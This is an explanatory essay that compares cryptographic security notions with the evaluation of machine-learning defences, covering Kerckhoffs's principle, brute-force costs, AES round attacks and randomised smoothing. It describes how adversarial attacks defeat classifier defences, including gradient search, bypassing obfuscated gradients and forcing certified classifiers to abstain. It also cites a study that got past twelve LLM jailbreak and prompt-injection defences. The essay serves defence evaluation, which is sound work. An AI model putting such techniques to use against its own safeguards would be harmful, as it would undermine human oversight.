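# Kerckhoffs's principle and attacker computing power in the evaluation of machine-learning defences

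## Kerckhoffs's principle and two meanings of "cannot be broken"

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key, a secret that its users can easily replace. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published it in 1883 as advice on military ciphers. Cryptographers still design by it, and researchers who test defences for machine-learning systems have adopted it. A defence is any change to a model, or to the software around it, intended to make the model harder to fool or misuse. Anyone who tests one must decide what the attacker knows and how much computing power the attacker can use, because the same defence can look strong or worthless depending on these assumptions.

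In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve defences for large language models and got past all of them. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that draw harmful help out of a model. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model will read. The researchers assume that the attacker has ample computing power. They accept a defence that rests on real computational complexity, but not one that a cluster of GPUs (the processors that train and run neural networks) can beat in 24 hours.

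An attacker with unlimited computing time could break both a weak jailbreak filter and nearly every cipher in daily use, including the encryption banks use. Cryptographers still call that encryption secure, and the reasoning for judging it differently from the filter predates computers.

### Kerckhoffs's conditions for a military cipher

Kerckhoffs taught German in Paris and, as Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, recounts, also campaigned for the invented language Volapük. His interest in ciphers was practical. Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, separated a cipher for a few people's private letters from a method that must serve an army's commanders for years. Plenty of ingenious schemes would do for the letters. The army's method had to meet six conditions:

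1. In practice, if not in mathematics, an enemy cannot decipher it.
2. It needs no secrecy, and its capture does no harm.
3. Correspondents can pass on and remember the key without written notes, and can change it when they like.
4. It works over the telegraph.
5. One person can carry and operate it.
6. It is easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

Nobody disputed the conditions on telegraphy, portability and ease, but some well-placed people resisted the demand for a cipher that the enemy could not decipher. They held that wartime orders matter for three or four hours, so a cipher that took that long to break would be good enough, especially if correspondents could change the key. In modern terms, they were recommending a fixed-budget defence, one that a set, feasible amount of ordinary computing will defeat, although in their day clerks did the computing.

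Kerckhoffs thought the argument was plausible but wrong. Some messages stay sensitive for more than a day, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. An enemy who has worked out a key can also read every later message under that key immediately, without repeating the work. Kerckhoffs considered changing keys essential in any system, but thought it unreliable in the confusion of a long campaign. His point about reusing a broken key applies to machine learning with little change. An attacker who uses a day of GPU time to find a prompt that works can use it again without repeating the search, or post it for others, until the defender notices and changes something.

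He had an embarrassing example of how little some official ciphers were worth. During the Russo-Turkish war a coded dispatch from a military attaché reached the French war ministry on a Sunday, when the man in charge of ciphers was away. The minister did not know the key and asked a staff officer to try without it. The officer had the text within hours. (He was the minister's son, so the secret stayed in the family.)

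Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" in the condition about capture to mean secrecy of the physical part of the system (tables, code dictionaries, machines), not of the key. An army that wants all its officers to use a cipher must distribute the apparatus widely, and the enemy may capture a copy in any skirmish, however loyal the officers are. If the apparatus must stay secret, only a few top commanders can therefore use enciphered correspondence. Kerckhoffs wanted the ministry to adopt only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

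Kerckhoffs's principle allows a system to depend on a secret key but not on a secret design, because a key is easier to replace. A key is small, and the few people who hold it can change it in minutes. If the design leaks, everyone needs new equipment and training, and every message remains exposed until they have them. Petitcolas concludes more generally that each secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

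Kerckhoffs's 1883 condition about deciphering distinguishes two meanings of "cannot be broken", though he had no theory of either. He wrote that a system meeting all his conditions could not be mathematically undecipherable but could be undecipherable in practice.

### Unconditional and computational security

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon describes a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, one for each key. Key number i turns a message M into a cryptogram E = T<sub>i</sub>M. The enemy knows the whole family and the probability of each key, and lacks only the value of i. Shannon's phrase "the enemy knows the system" became known as Shannon's maxim.

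Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face, and he had two replies. First, if the enemy is unsure which of three ciphers is in use, the analyst can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key, and the mathematics does not change. Second, he called the assumption that the enemy knows the system "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a system's users must expect the enemy to find it out eventually. Under this assumption, a system with only one possible key has no secrecy, since the enemy can reverse the transformation as easily as the intended reader.

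Unconditional security, also called information-theoretic security, holds even against an unbounded attacker, one with unlimited computing power and time. Shannon defined it for ciphers as perfect secrecy, which requires that P(M | E) = P(M) for every message M and cryptogram E. Seeing the cryptogram does not change the probability the enemy assigns to any message.

The one-time pad, which Shannon knew as the Vernam system, achieves this. To send the six letters ATTACK, a general draws six letters at random as a key, adds them to the message letter by letter (counting A as 0 and wrapping round after Z), and never uses that key again. An enemy with unlimited computing can try all 26<sup>6</sup> keys, about 309 million, but this produces every possible six-letter string, including ATTACK and DEFEND. More computing does not help, because nothing in the cryptogram favours one string over another.

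Shannon proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Under any one key, different messages give different cryptograms, so there are at least as many cryptograms as messages. Each message must be able to produce every one of those cryptograms, because otherwise seeing a cryptogram could rule out a message and the enemy would learn something. A given message needs a different key for each cryptogram, so there must be at least as many keys as messages. For a long correspondence, the key must be as long as everything the parties will ever write, which nobody can memorise. Perfect secrecy is therefore possible but fails Kerckhoffs's condition on keys, much as he had suspected.

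Ciphers with short keys lack the unconditional guarantee. Simple substitution, for example, replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout the message. It has 26! keys, more than 10<sup>26</sup>, but English is so repetitive that about 30 letters of cryptogram usually fit only one sensible message. Beyond that length, the message is protected only by the work needed to find the answer. Shannon estimated that a machine trying one key every microsecond would need trillions of years.

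The number of possible keys overstates how hard a newspaper cryptogram is to solve. A solver guesses which symbol stands for E, checks the guess against the text, and rules out a huge number of keys at once. If every test could halve the remaining keys, 88 tests would be enough. The strength of a short-key cipher depends on the best method of attack, and the number of keys sets only an upper limit on it.

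Shannon measured practical secrecy by the average work, in man-hours, needed to find the key. He described cipher design as a two-move game in which the designer picks a system and the codebreaker, knowing that choice, picks a method of attack. The designer has to be sure that no method breaks the system easily, not just that the standard ones fail, and Shannon noted that many ciphers built to resist all known attacks had later been broken by new ones. One remedy he suggested was to build the cipher so that breaking it requires solving a problem already known to be laborious.

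Cryptographers now call this kind of strength computational security, meaning that a system is secure only because breaking it would take an infeasible amount of computation. In the textbook *Cryptography*, Douglas Stinson defines a system as computationally secure if the best algorithm for breaking it needs at least N operations, for some very large N, but he adds that nobody can prove this of any known practical system. Cryptographers instead rely on a hardness assumption, the unproved belief that nobody can solve a specified mathematical problem with feasible computation. They assume a bounded attacker, who can perform only a feasible amount of computation. In theoretical work, "feasible" usually means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

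NIST, the US standards agency, defines *security strength*, or "bits of security", in terms of the number of operations needed to break an algorithm. By the usual convention, a system has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2<sup>n</sup> operations. Simple substitution has an 88-bit key but almost no bits of security. A security parameter is a number, such as the length of the key, that the defender can raise to make the attacker's work grow much faster than the defender's own. In a well-designed cipher, one extra bit of key doubles the work of trying every key but adds almost no work for the users.

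### From ciphers to classifiers

Much of the work on machine-learning defences concerns adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. For an image classifier, the usual formal definition uses a distance measure D and a small limit ε. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example for an original x if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. A common choice of D is the largest change to any single pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.031 allows each pixel to change by about 8 of 256 levels, which a viewer will hardly notice.

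An attacker who has the model can search for such an image by computing the model's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the model's error. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, brings the result back inside the limit, and repeats. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used between 100 and 10,000 such steps, depending on how many each search needed to converge.

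A machine-learning defence makes sense only relative to a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted actions and resources under which the defence should work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could show the defence to be wrong. Goals vary with the system under attack. Someone attacking a malware detector, for example, wants a malicious program to pass as harmless, and has no use for making a harmless program look malicious. The threat model must also limit the permitted actions, because otherwise an attacker could change an image classifier's output by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

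An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the model and the defence, including the model's parameters. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack after the defence is finished, using knowledge of that particular defence. Testers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attack reaches its stated goal.

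A cipher needs a secret key, but a classifier can be secure without any secrets. If no adversarial example exists within the limit, even an attacker who knows every parameter and has unlimited computing power will find none. This is the machine-learning counterpart of unconditional security. The counterpart of computational security is a model for which adversarial examples exist but no feasible search finds them.

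A tester cannot easily distinguish either of these by experiment from a much weaker case, in which adversarial examples exist but one particular search missed them. The tester wants to know the worst outcome over all permitted inputs, but usually nobody can compute it exactly. Every attack gives only an estimate, and a weak attack makes the defence look stronger than it is. Some defences spoil the gradient, for instance by passing the image through a step that has no useful derivative. This misdirects gradient-based attacks, but an attacker who estimates the gradient some other way can still find the adversarial examples.

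### What a machine-learning defence may keep secret

Carlini and colleagues explicitly applied Kerckhoffs's principle to machine-learning defences. They wrote that a threat model should give the attacker complete knowledge of how the defence works, and that designers should not rely on hiding the algorithm even when they allow only black-box access. Some secrets remain legitimate, as keys do in cryptography, if they meet at least two conditions: the defender must be able to generate a new secret efficiently after a leak, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract any information about the secret.

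Randomness passes this test if the system draws it afresh for each input. For example, a defence might resize every incoming image by a random amount. The attacker may know the range of sizes and their probabilities but cannot know the next draw, and past draws are of no use. A fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output of the network fails. If the undefended model gives an image a score of 0.70 and the defended system returns 0.73, an attacker who can work out the expected score can subtract it from the returned score and learn that part of the secret, 0.03, from a single query. The defender could easily replace the vector, but the attacker could recover the new one in the same way with the next query.

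A secret that passes both tests is legitimate, but the defence may still be weak. For example, an attacker who cannot predict the next random resizing can still look for an image that fools the model under most resizings.

A model's parameters make a poor key because replacing them means repeating the training, which can be slow and expensive. Athalye and colleagues nevertheless include them among the things a defender might keep secret. For a threat model to be compelling, they require at least that the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm and can query the model. Under the stricter white-box standard of 2019, the attacker also knows the parameters.

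### Why assume so much knowledge and so much computing

One reason to assume that attackers fully know a defence is that secrets get out. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes that attackers know the detector they are trying to evade, because many detectors' structure or source code is public and attackers can infer the rest or get it by breaking into a network. Kerckhoffs reasoned the same way about captured codebooks. Many real attackers know far less, but a defender can't safely rely on that.

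A white-box result is also logically stronger, because robustness against an attacker who knows everything implies robustness against one who knows less, but not the reverse. This makes it more useful even to people who are not worried about attackers. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas someone who knows the system and searches for the failure is much more likely to find it.

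*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (October 2026) shows how a defence can weaken when the attacker knows how it works. FPGAs are reconfigurable chips, and customers who share one can leak information to each other through its power consumption. The researchers proposed a defence that alters the leaked signal according to a fixed, public rule. At its strongest setting, it held one attacking network, ViT-L/16, to 45.5% accuracy. When the attacker applied the same rule to the training data and retrained the network, accuracy rose to 56.5%. Accuracy recovered for all five networks tested. The researchers withdrew any claim of security against an adaptive attacker and classed the defence as obfuscation. The rule had no replaceable key, so nothing remained secret once the attacker knew it.

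Assuming that an attacker has ample computing power needs a separate justification, since an attacker can know everything about a defence and still have little computing power. Athalye and colleagues objected to evaluations that artificially limited the attacker, for example to fewer than several thousand search steps. If an attack succeeds equally often against two defences but takes one second against the first and ten seconds against the second, the second defence is no more robust. Athalye and colleagues also defeated a random-resizing defence by optimising over its random choices, although its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible".

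The remark about seconds does not apply to cryptography, although ciphers also only slow attacks down, because a cipher's delay can be far larger and its designer controls it. A tenfold delay adds a little over three bits of security. A cipher's designer can add three bits, or sixty, by lengthening the key. The ten-second defence has no comparable setting, and an attacker can cancel the delay by renting ten machines. Delay is useful when a message loses its value quickly, as Shannon acknowledged when he wrote of holding the enemy up until the information is obsolete. But a defended model may stay in service for months, and a single successful attack may be reusable, so this exception seldom applies to it.

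Another reason is that the failure of a low-effort attack doesn't show that a stronger one would fail. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who takes as long as necessary to develop the best attack. This is sound advice against stopping early, but the phrase also makes it easy to confuse a patient attacker with an all-powerful one.

This comparison involves three separate assumptions about the attacker. Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker knows everything about the system except the key, but assumes nothing about computing power. Modern encryption assumes that the attacker's computing power is large but finite, as do Nasr and colleagues when they allow an exception for real complexity. Perfect secrecy assumes unlimited computing power, and hardly any system in daily use would be secure against such an attacker. The table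 keeps the attacker's knowledge fixed and varies only the computing power.

| System | A day on a GPU cluster | Any feasible computation | Unlimited computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time pad, correctly used | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Modern short-key cipher | Holds | Holds if the hardness assumption is true | Fails |
| Classifier with no adversarial example inside the limit | Holds | Holds | Holds |
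| Defence that a day of GPU time defeats | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Both critics and designers of defences make mistakes when they confuse the two meanings. A critic may show that unlimited computing power would defeat a defence, but the same is true of the encryption on a bank's website. A designer who replies that the attack takes a lot of computing, as breaking encryption does, still has to say how much, and whether the defender can raise that amount faster than attackers can gain computing power.

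## How cryptographic hardness compares with a day of GPU time

The simplest attack on a cipher is to try every key. The time it takes is the number of keys divided by the number an attacker can test per second. Tezcan and Leander (2025), in *GPU Assisted Brute Force Cryptanalysis of GPRS, GSM, RFID, and TETRA*, give that rate for seven ciphers on one Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming graphics card. The fastest was SPECK, a lightweight cipher from the US National Security Agency, at about 1.1 × 10<sup>11</sup> keys a second for the version with a 96-bit key. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, ran at 2.7 × 10<sup>10</sup>. A round figure of 10<sup>11</sup> keys a second is therefore somewhat generous to the attacker.

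Better hardware would not change this figure much. Tezcan and Leander expect the card's successor, the RTX 5090, to be about a quarter faster at best. The processors in AI data centres are no quicker at this kind of work. Password guessing also consists of simple repeated trials, and in Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*, the RTX 5090 guessed passwords faster than both Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI300X.

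At 10<sup>11</sup> trials per second, one GPU makes 8.64 × 10<sup>15</sup> trials a day, or about 2<sup>53</sup>. A thousand GPUs make about 2<sup>63</sup>, only ten bits more.

The Bitcoin network gives an idea of how much simple computing anyone has ever assembled for one purpose. Its miners compute hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, and compete to find one that falls below a target. Analysts can infer the hash rate from the difficulty, a number that the software resets about every two weeks, because finding one block of transactions takes about 2<sup>32</sup> hashes per unit of difficulty. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives a difficulty of 134.82 trillion for 14 to 27 November 2026, with a new block every 9 minutes 18 seconds. That comes to 1.04 × 10<sup>21</sup> hashes a second, which would take about ten billion GPUs at the round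 rate. Mining chips can compute only Bitcoin's hash, so they couldn't test cipher keys, but a government could in principle build something similar that did.

| Key length | One GPU | A thousand GPUs | Bitcoin network's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 8 days | 12 minutes | 0.07 milliseconds |
| 80 bits | 380,000 years | 380 years | 19 minutes |
| 128 bits | 10<sup>20</sup> years | 10<sup>17</sup> years | 10 billion years |

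These times are for trying every key; on average, an attacker finds the right one halfway through. Anyone can break a 56-bit key. An 80-bit key is safe from a hobbyist but not from an attacker who can build specialised chips on a huge scale. Trying every 128-bit key would take the whole Bitcoin network most of the age of the universe.

Some systems still in use fall in the upper part of the table. Older mobile-phone standards use the cipher KASUMI with a 64-bit key, and Tezcan and Leander calculate that 2,400 RTX 4090 cards would find any such key within 38 hours. TETRA, a radio standard for police and armed forces, uses 80-bit keys. Finding a key for one of its ciphers, TEA3, within a year would take at least 1.36 million cards, but another, TEA1, reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits, which a single card can search in about a second. NIST recommends at least 112 bits now and at least 128 for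 keys in use after 2030.

A step in an attack on a neural network takes much more computing than a key trial. If each step takes a tenth of a second, a GPU can run only 864,000 steps in a day, or about 2<sup>20</sup>. This doesn't make the network's defence weaker or stronger than a 53-bit key, because the attacker has used the same GPU for a day in both cases. The fair comparison is the amount of computing, not the number of attempts.

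### How a $250,000 machine found a DES key

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which has a 56-bit key, in 1977. By 1998 volunteers had twice cracked DES messages by pooling large numbers of computers over the internet. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, wanted to show that a single purpose-built machine could do the same, and built one in less than a year for under $250,000.

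EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998) describes a simple design in which an ordinary personal computer set the starting points for a search by a large array of custom chips and periodically checked them for promising keys. It then tested those keys more strictly. Rambus, a chip company, puts the number of active search units at more than 37,000.

The machine tested more than 88 billion keys a second against a message that the company RSA had set as a public challenge. It found the right key after 56 hours, on 15 July 1998. The message read, "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys."

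At 88 billion keys a second, 56 hours covers about 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> keys, a quarter of the total. The run was slightly lucky, since an average search would have taken nearly five days and a full one nine and a half. Six months later, according to EFF (1999), the same machine and almost 100,000 PCs together found another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

By Tezcan and Leander's figures, one RTX 4090 tests about 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> DES keys a second, so six gaming cards now match the 1998 machine. DES had become a fixed-budget defence. The cipher had not changed since 1977, but computing had become cheaper and the standard did not allow a longer key. Cryptographers could move to ciphers with longer keys, as the solution to the challenge recommended.

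### What a security parameter buys

Ciphers differ from machine-learning defences in more than the amount of computation needed to break them. A defence that took a million GPU-days to beat would still fall well short of a good cipher, because that figure only describes the computation an attack needs today. A cipher's designer can raise that amount with little effort by lengthening the key.

SPECK shows how key length affects both users and attackers, because it comes in several key lengths and testing a key means running the cipher. The rate at which a GPU tests keys is therefore also a rough measure of how fast an honest user can encrypt. An RTX 4090 runs the 64-bit version about 79 billion times a second and the 128-bit version about 42 billion times. Doubling the key length from 64 to 128 bits makes each encryption take not quite twice as long, though each one covers four times as much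 text. It also multiplies the number of keys by 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 18 billion billion. To search the whole key space in a year, an attacker needs about 8 cards for the 64-bit version, 1,575 for the 72-bit version, 22 billion for the 96-bit version and 2.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> for the 128-bit version.

Theorists describe cryptographic hardness by how the required computation grows with the security parameter, n. Growth is polynomial if the computation scales as, for example, n<sup>3</sup>, and exponential if adding one to n multiplies the computation by a fixed factor, as with 2<sup>n</sup>.

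| n | n<sup>3</sup> | 2<sup>n</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 1.0 × 10<sup>6</sup> |
| 40 | 64,000 | 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| 80 | 512,000 | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 160 | 4,096,000 | 1.5 × 10<sup>48</sup> |

At n = 10, n³ steps and 2ⁿ steps are almost the same amount of work. Each doubling of n then multiplies the polynomial number of steps by eight but squares the exponential one. A designer wants the users' work to grow polynomially with n and the attacker's exponentially, because a modest increase in n then adds more work for the attacker than any plausible improvement in hardware could offset.

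Whether a particular system is safe depends on the actual number of steps an attack takes, which the labels "exponential" and "polynomial" do not specify. An exponential attack of 2<sup>n</sup> steps takes a GPU about a hundredth of a second at n = 30, while a polynomial attack of n<sup>10</sup> steps needs 10<sup>30</sup> steps at n = 1,000, more than anyone can run.

Many machine-learning defences have no setting of this kind, and others have one that increases the developer's work along with the attacker's. Suppose a developer runs every image through ten separately trained classifiers and takes a vote. An attacker who knows this computes ten gradients at each step instead of one, so the attack takes about ten times as long. But the developer also does ten times the work for every honest user's image, while the attacker may need to succeed only once. If attacking one classifier takes a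 GPU-day, the developer would need about 2<sup>75</sup> classifiers before the attack took as much computation as searching for a 128-bit key. Voting might still help by making adversarial examples rarer, but that would be a different kind of protection, and a tester would have to check for it directly.

### Five, six and seven rounds of AES

A cipher's designer can adjust the number of rounds as well as the key length. AES scrambles each block of data by repeating much the same operation, and each repetition is called a round. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has ten rounds. Cryptanalysts, who look for ways to break ciphers, routinely practise on versions with fewer rounds, and their results show how steeply the work needed for an attack can increase as rounds are added.

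*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI models can break ciphers, collects the best attacks known as of July 2026. The last column converts these attacks into running time on one GPU at 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second.

| Rounds of AES | Operations in the best attack | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 2<sup>16</sup> | under a microsecond |
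| 6 | about 2<sup>40</sup> | 11 seconds |
| 7 | about 2<sup>99</sup> | 200 billion years |
| 10 (in use) | not much below 2<sup>128</sup> | around 10<sup>20</sup> years |

Going from five rounds to seven adds 40% to the work of encrypting but multiplies the work of the attack by 2<sup>83</sup>, mostly because of the seventh round. Cryptanalysts still count the seven-round attack as a success, since it takes less work than trying all 2<sup>128</sup> keys. Nobody could carry it out, because it would take too long and would need 2<sup>97</sup> blocks of text encrypted under the victim's key, or about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> bytes. Later that month Anthropic announced an attack, found with the help of an AI model, that The Hacker News (2026) described as 200 to 800 times faster, a saving of eight to ten bits.

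The steps between these figures are very uneven, and no formula would have predicted them. Fluri and colleagues describe a threshold effect, in which a cipher may stay secure as a designer begins to weaken it and then fail completely. They also warn that a method which breaks a weakened version may not work at all on the full one. The table shows only that small additions to a cipher can make the best known attack require vastly more computation, not that ten rounds are enough.

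Designers allow for this by using more rounds than the best attack can break, but the number of extra rounds varies. In the same collection, the best attack on ChaCha, another widely used cipher, breaks 7 of its 20 rounds. The best attack on Present-80, a cipher for small devices, breaks 29 of 31, but it takes about 2<sup>79</sup> operations, which is only about twice as fast as trying every 80-bit key.

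### A scale of success probabilities

People who work on machine-learning security often express the gap between the fields with a different set of numbers, which David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, proposed in a 2018 keynote. In *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018), he put the probability that an attack succeeds against a state-of-the-art defence at 2<sup>-128</sup> in cryptography, 2<sup>-32</sup> in the security of ordinary computer systems, and about one half in machine learning. He added that cryptographers require proofs and systems researchers commonly supply them, and described the status of proofs in machine learning as "making progress?"

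In the 2019 talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini credited the scale to Evans and added the point at which each field considers a defence broken.

| Field | Attacker's chance of success | Broken if the chance reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2<sup>-128</sup> | 2<sup>-127</sup> |
| Systems security | 2<sup>-32</sup> | 2<sup>-20</sup> |
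| Machine learning | 2<sup>-1</sup> | 2<sup>0</sup>, or certainty |

In both cryptography and machine learning, an attacker breaks a defence by doubling the chance of success. That leaves the cryptographer with 127 bits of security and the machine-learning defender with none. Carlini used this scale to argue that research on adversarial examples is closer to cryptography before Shannon, when the field lacked even the right definitions. Some people make a more flattering comparison to cryptography in the 1990s, when the field had good tools and was replacing its weaker ciphers.

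The scale is memorable and fairly describes how far apart the fields' ambitions are. But it measures the probability of success, which means little without the amount of computing used, so it can't be read as a list of bits of security. The figure for cryptography is the chance of guessing a 128-bit key in one try. An attacker who spends a GPU-day makes 2<sup>53</sup> tries and raises the chance to 2<sup>-75</sup>. A thousand GPU-days raise it to 2<sup>-65</sup>.

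In machine learning, by contrast, "one half" usually means that an attack succeeded on half of a set of test images, using as much computing power as the tester chose. The attack may work every time on those images and never on the others. The figure is also the same whether the defence fails on half the images after one second or after a year.

### Why the number of bits depends on prices

Bits of security measure work, but the amount of work in an "operation" varies. Even for simple key trials, the RTX 4090 tests SPECK keys about seven times as fast as DES keys, a difference of nearly three bits. The larger difficulty is that attacks use resources besides time.

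The attack on seven-round AES has more than one version. The version in CryptanalysisBench takes 2<sup>99</sup> operations, 2<sup>97</sup> blocks of data and 2<sup>98</sup> units of memory. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, the paper behind Anthropic's announcement, starts from an older version that also takes 2<sup>99</sup> operations but needs 2<sup>105</sup> blocks of data and only 2<sup>90</sup> units of memory. Since the two take equal time, an attacker would choose between them based on whether memory or data is harder to obtain.

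Gupta and Rana (2026), in *GAUGE*, argue that a number of bits therefore belongs to a cipher and a cost model together, the cost model being a rule for how much each of the attacker's resources counts. In the simplest case they consider, with only time and memory, the formula is

bits = log<sub>2</sub>(time) + c × log<sub>2</sub>(memory)

where c is the price of memory. At c = 0 memory is free, and at c = 1 the cost is time multiplied by memory.

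Their main example is ML-KEM-768, an encryption standard that NIST adopted to withstand quantum computers. NIST places it in the same strength category as AES-192, the version of AES with a 192-bit key. The best attack on ML-KEM-768 takes about 2<sup>186</sup> steps and 2<sup>132</sup> units of memory, so its strength is 186 + 132c bits. Searching for an AES-192 key needs hardly any memory, so the strength of AES-192 is 192 bits for any value of c. ML-KEM-768 is therefore 6 bits weaker than AES-192 if memory is ignored (c = 0) and 126 bits stronger if c = 1. The ranking flips at c = 0.045, which gives memory very little weight.

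Gupta and Rana do not treat either answer as a mistake. Each convention they compare has published defenders, and they say that NIST counts memory while the French and German security agencies do not. They prove that when changing the cost model reverses the ranking of two systems, no single rating can reflect the costs faithfully, rank every pair of systems and be independent of the cost model. They recommend that standards bodies publish a system's strength under a range of cost assumptions instead of one number.

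This complicates the choice between two strong systems, but the difference between strong and weak systems remains clear. The Bitcoin network computes about 2<sup>95</sup> hashes a year, so an attack on ML-KEM-768 is hopeless whether it is estimated at 186 bits or 318. Accounting conventions matter much more near the limit of what an attacker can carry out, where machine-learning defences tend to sit. An attack that takes 2<sup>60</sup> simple operations would occupy one GPU for more than four months. If the estimate were six bits lower, which is the gap between ML-KEM-768 and AES-192, the attack would take about two days.

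## Guarantees that hold whatever the attacker can compute

A few guarantees in machine learning, like the one-time pad's, need no hardness assumption. One is certified robustness, a proof that no change below a given size to a particular input will alter a model's output. Another is differential privacy, a limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person.

### How randomised smoothing certifies an image

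Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, into one that comes with proofs. Others had proposed the method with looser guarantees before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest one possible. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the image, which means changing every pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Its output is the class that the base classifier is most likely to give the noisy image. Nobody can calculate that probability exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

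1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image, run the base classifier on each, and note the most common class, say "cat".
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many of them the base classifier labels "cat".
3. From that count, work out a lower bound p on the true probability of "cat", with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
4. If p is more than one half, certify the radius R = σΦ<sup>-1</sup>(p). Otherwise, abstain.

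Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ<sup>-1</sup> converts a share back into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ = 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "cat". Then p = 0.99, Φ<sup>-1</sup>(0.99) is about 2.33, and R is about 1.16.

The radius is an ℓ<sub>2</sub> distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values. An attacker limited to a distance of 1.16 could change 1,000 of them by 9 levels out of 255 each, or all of them by less than one level. The noise has a much larger ℓ<sub>2</sub> size, about 194, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that it may "drown out" the attacker's change.

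The proof works by finding the worst case. Moving the image a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and the attacker wants a move after which "cat" is no longer the most likely label. Among all the base classifiers that label at least a share p of the original cloud "cat", the most vulnerable one has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that classifier, the probability of "cat" after the move is

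Φ(Φ<sup>-1</sup>(p) − d/σ).

With the figures above, it falls from 99% to 91% at a distance of 0.5, to 63% at 1.0, and to 50% at 1.16. Every other base classifier with the same p does at least as well. Without knowing more about the base classifier, we cannot guarantee a larger radius, because any longer move changes the smoothed output of some classifier with the same p.

The argument does not depend on how hard the attacker searches. An attacker with unlimited computing power who knows every parameter could check every image within 1.16 of the original, and the smoothed classifier's most likely class would be "cat" for all of them.

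### What an attacker can still do

In practice the system classifies from a limited number of noisy copies and abstains when the leading classes are too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make it abstain most of the time by choosing an image just inside the radius whose noisy copies split almost evenly between the leading classes. An unlucky sample can also produce the wrong class, with a small probability that the defender sets. If the system draws fresh noise for every query, an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly until this happens. This takes repeated queries rather than computing power, and the defender can reduce the risk by using more copies.

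A certificate covers one input and one kind of change. Shifting a photograph sideways by a single pixel is hardly noticeable to a viewer, but it usually moves the image much further than the certified radius of 1.16, so the certificate does not apply. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate establishes only that the label is stable, not that it is right, and that a model confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood.

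The computation the defender needs grows quickly with the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, and ten times as many copies raise it to about 4.35σ. A longer cipher key, by contrast, puts nearly all the extra work on the attacker. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet photographs by the 2019 method at more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or about two months on one GPU. Classifying an image without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

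The defender could choose a larger σ instead, but more noise hides more of the picture. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and certifies out to a given radius.

| Noise σ | Radius 0 (no attack) | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
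|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 4.9% |

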